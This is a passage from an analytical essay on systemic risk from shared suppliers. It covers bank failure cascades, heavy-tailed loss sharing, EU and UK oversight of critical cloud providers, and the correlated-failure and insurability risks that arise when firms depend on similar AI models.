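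Cascades can reverse the argument. The example assumes that one bank's failure leaves the other unharmed. If either bank's failure would bring down the other, both would fail 19% of the time with separate portfolios, compared with 2% with identical ones. Keeping risks separate protects against a common cause, but it also produces more first failures that can start a cascade. Regulators therefore need to estimate the propagation ratio λ before they can decide how different they want banks, or banks' suppliers, to be.

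*Diversification disasters* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2011) shows that the harm from too much risk-sharing depends on how the losses are distributed, and that the best outcome for society can involve less sharing and fewer massive collapses. If very large losses are common enough, sharing may not even help the firms that do it.

Suppose the chance that a firm loses more than *x* million dollars is 1/√x. It then has a 1% chance of losing more than $10 billion. If two such firms agree to split their losses equally, each pays more than $10 billion whenever their losses total more than $20 billion. This usually happens because one firm alone loses about that much, so the chance is about 2/√20,000, or 1.4%. The agreement makes a loss of more than $10 billion more likely for each firm and ensures that both suffer it together. If the chance of a loss fell much faster with its size, as 1/x²,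 sharing would roughly halve each firm's chance of a very large loss.

Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) prove in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* that this happens for a class of losses whose mathematical average is infinite. Real losses are limited, so this is an extreme case, but it is a useful warning to companies that plan to pool their cyberattack losses, because a few enormous incidents may account for most of the total.

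### What the EU and UK rules require

The British rules grew out of a concern about concentration. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, began monitoring the risk from cloud suppliers in 2018. According to HM Treasury (2024), the committee concluded in 2021 that growing reliance on a small number of suppliers could increase risks to financial stability "in the absence of greater direct regulatory oversight". The committee already leaned towards guarding the suppliers, since it called for more oversight rather than more suppliers.

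A system Parliament created in 2023 lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a *critical third party*, which brings it under the supervision of the Bank of England and two other financial regulators. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) explains that the regulators' rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but apply to a supplier only once the Treasury has designated it. AWS had not yet been designated when its services failed in October 2025, so the rules did not apply to it.

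The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026, five years after the committee's conclusion. They cover companies belonging to Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The Treasury plans to add others over time, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

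The EU's *Digital Operational Resilience Act*, or DORA, has applied since January 2025. According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), its main requirements are that financial firms manage their technology risks, report incidents, test their systems and control risks from suppliers. EU authorities also oversee critical technology suppliers directly. Escode's *The UK Critical Third Party (CTP) Regime* reports that the EU published its first list of these suppliers before the UK did.

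British financial firms have similar duties of their own. They must identify their important services, set the maximum disruption each could tolerate, and show that they could stay within those limits in a severe but plausible emergency. Designating a supplier does not relieve its customers of these duties.

### Whether the rules reduce concentration

The EU and UK rules mainly guard against failures at suppliers that many firms share. Neither caps a supplier's market share, a measure that Geer and colleagues proposed for operating systems in 2003. The rules could still reduce firms' dependence on one supplier, because a bank that must keep payments running through a long outage has a reason to arrange a fallback.

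Each bank tests its fallback alone, so the tests can miss a shortage of backup capacity. If 100 banks use one cloud company and all choose the same rival as their backup, each can pass by moving its work to the rival on a different day. If the first company fails, all 100 will try to move at once, but the rival may have room for only 20. A regulator that sees every bank's plans could notice this and ask some banks to choose a different backup, as in the banking example, where a small difference between portfolios had little downside for each bank.

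Guarding could also increase concentration. If supervision makes the largest suppliers more reliable while small ones stay as they are, more customers have reason to switch to the largest. The average customer would then have fewer outages, but each of the rare failures would affect more customers. Whether society gains depends on *J*, which may differ greatly between a payment system and a service that customers can do without for a day.

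Supervisors can still get a supplier to do things that a single customer probably can't. A regulator with authority over AWS, for example, could press it to rehearse the kind of restart that prolonged its 2025 outage and to show that critical functions in one region don't depend on another region. Guarding a supplier this way shortens outages and weakens cascades inside it, even if the number of customers stays the same.

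It is too early to judge the British system by counting outages. Suppose each of the four designated suppliers has one serious outage every five years on average. Even if supervision had no effect, there would be a 72% chance of no serious outage in the first five months. If supervision immediately halved the rate, the chance would be 85%. It would take several years without a serious outage to tell the two apart, so tests and rehearsals will probably provide evidence sooner than outages will.

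### Why AI is harder to supervise

AI model developers present the same problem as cloud companies. Shelby points out that if many financial services depend on the same few models, a firm can't see how widely others share its dependence and can't correct the problem alone. The first four British designations all went to cloud and technology suppliers, none of which specialises in AI models.

Supervision designed for outages may also miss failures that are more distinctive of AI. Shelby describes a bank that starts lending to a new group of customers. Its credit-scoring model still scores every application on time, but the scores become less accurate because the new customers differ from the people in its training data. If the bank has defined failure as several hours without service, its monitoring will show no failure. Shelby proposes that firms decide in advance how inaccurate a model can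 become before they count the service as failed.

A bank may not know enough about its supplier's model to set such a limit. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, give three reasons. A developer may keep a known weakness confidential, or may not know about it. The weakness may also arise only when one company's model interacts with another company's software, so nobody could have found it by examining either one alone. Reed and colleagues, whose work Microsoft helped to fund, want the bank to remain mainly responsible but want regulators to recognise suppliers' part in creating the risk.

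### Suppliers that differ only in name

Spreading out also has a problem with hidden connections. In November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI resilience challenge*, based on interviews with 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists. According to Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, the report describes two ways AI losses can spread. In "concentration", organisations depend on the same supplier, model or infrastructure. In "correlation", systems without a common supplier fail in similar ways because they use similar data, designs or assumptions. Both produce failures that are correlated in the usual statistical sense, so the report uses "correlation" more narrowly than usual.

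Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) explains that a firm that buys AI services from two companies may find that both use the same underlying model or rent computers from the same cloud company. Suppose each service is down 1% of the time, and outages at a shared cloud company account for 0.3 percentage points of that. A firm that can switch freely between the services is then down about 0.3% of the time, thirty times the 0.01% it would expect if they failed independently.

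The interviews identify possible dangers but don't measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. Zurich also sells insurance, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, though it would have to pay if many customers claimed at once. Zurich's main example of shared technology is the CrowdStrike outage, which didn't involve AI.

Zurich recommends that organisations trace their dependence on AI beyond their direct suppliers. This would reveal a shared cloud company, but not that two unrelated models make the same mistakes. A firm could check for that by giving both models the same difficult cases and comparing their errors. Zurich also recommends limiting what AI systems may do and testing whether staff can override their decisions or keep essential work going without them. These measures help whether systems fail because they share a supplier or because their models make the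 same mistakes.

Insurers have a particular reason to look for hidden connections. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance each year of making a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $10 million a year, and if the claims are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If a tenth of the risk instead comes from a weakness that all the firms share, then once in a thousand years, on average, every firm claims together and the insurer owes $1 billion, 100 times what it expects to pay in a year.

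The report therefore treats insurability as a test of whether AI risks are still manageable. According to Cueto, it lists rising premiums, lower cover limits, more exclusions and stricter documentation requirements as possible early warnings. It also suggests that governments may have to share the largest losses, as some already do for natural disasters and terrorism.

Insurers did not seem alarmed about AI in the summer of 2026, judging by their policy exclusions. Cueto cites an August Reuters report that QBE, Beazley and other insurers were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies applied to AI, not adding exclusions. This is only mildly reassuring, because an insurer that excludes AI losses while its rivals cover them may lose customers. Insurers can also underestimate a connection that has not yet produced a claim, as the rating agencies did with mortgages.
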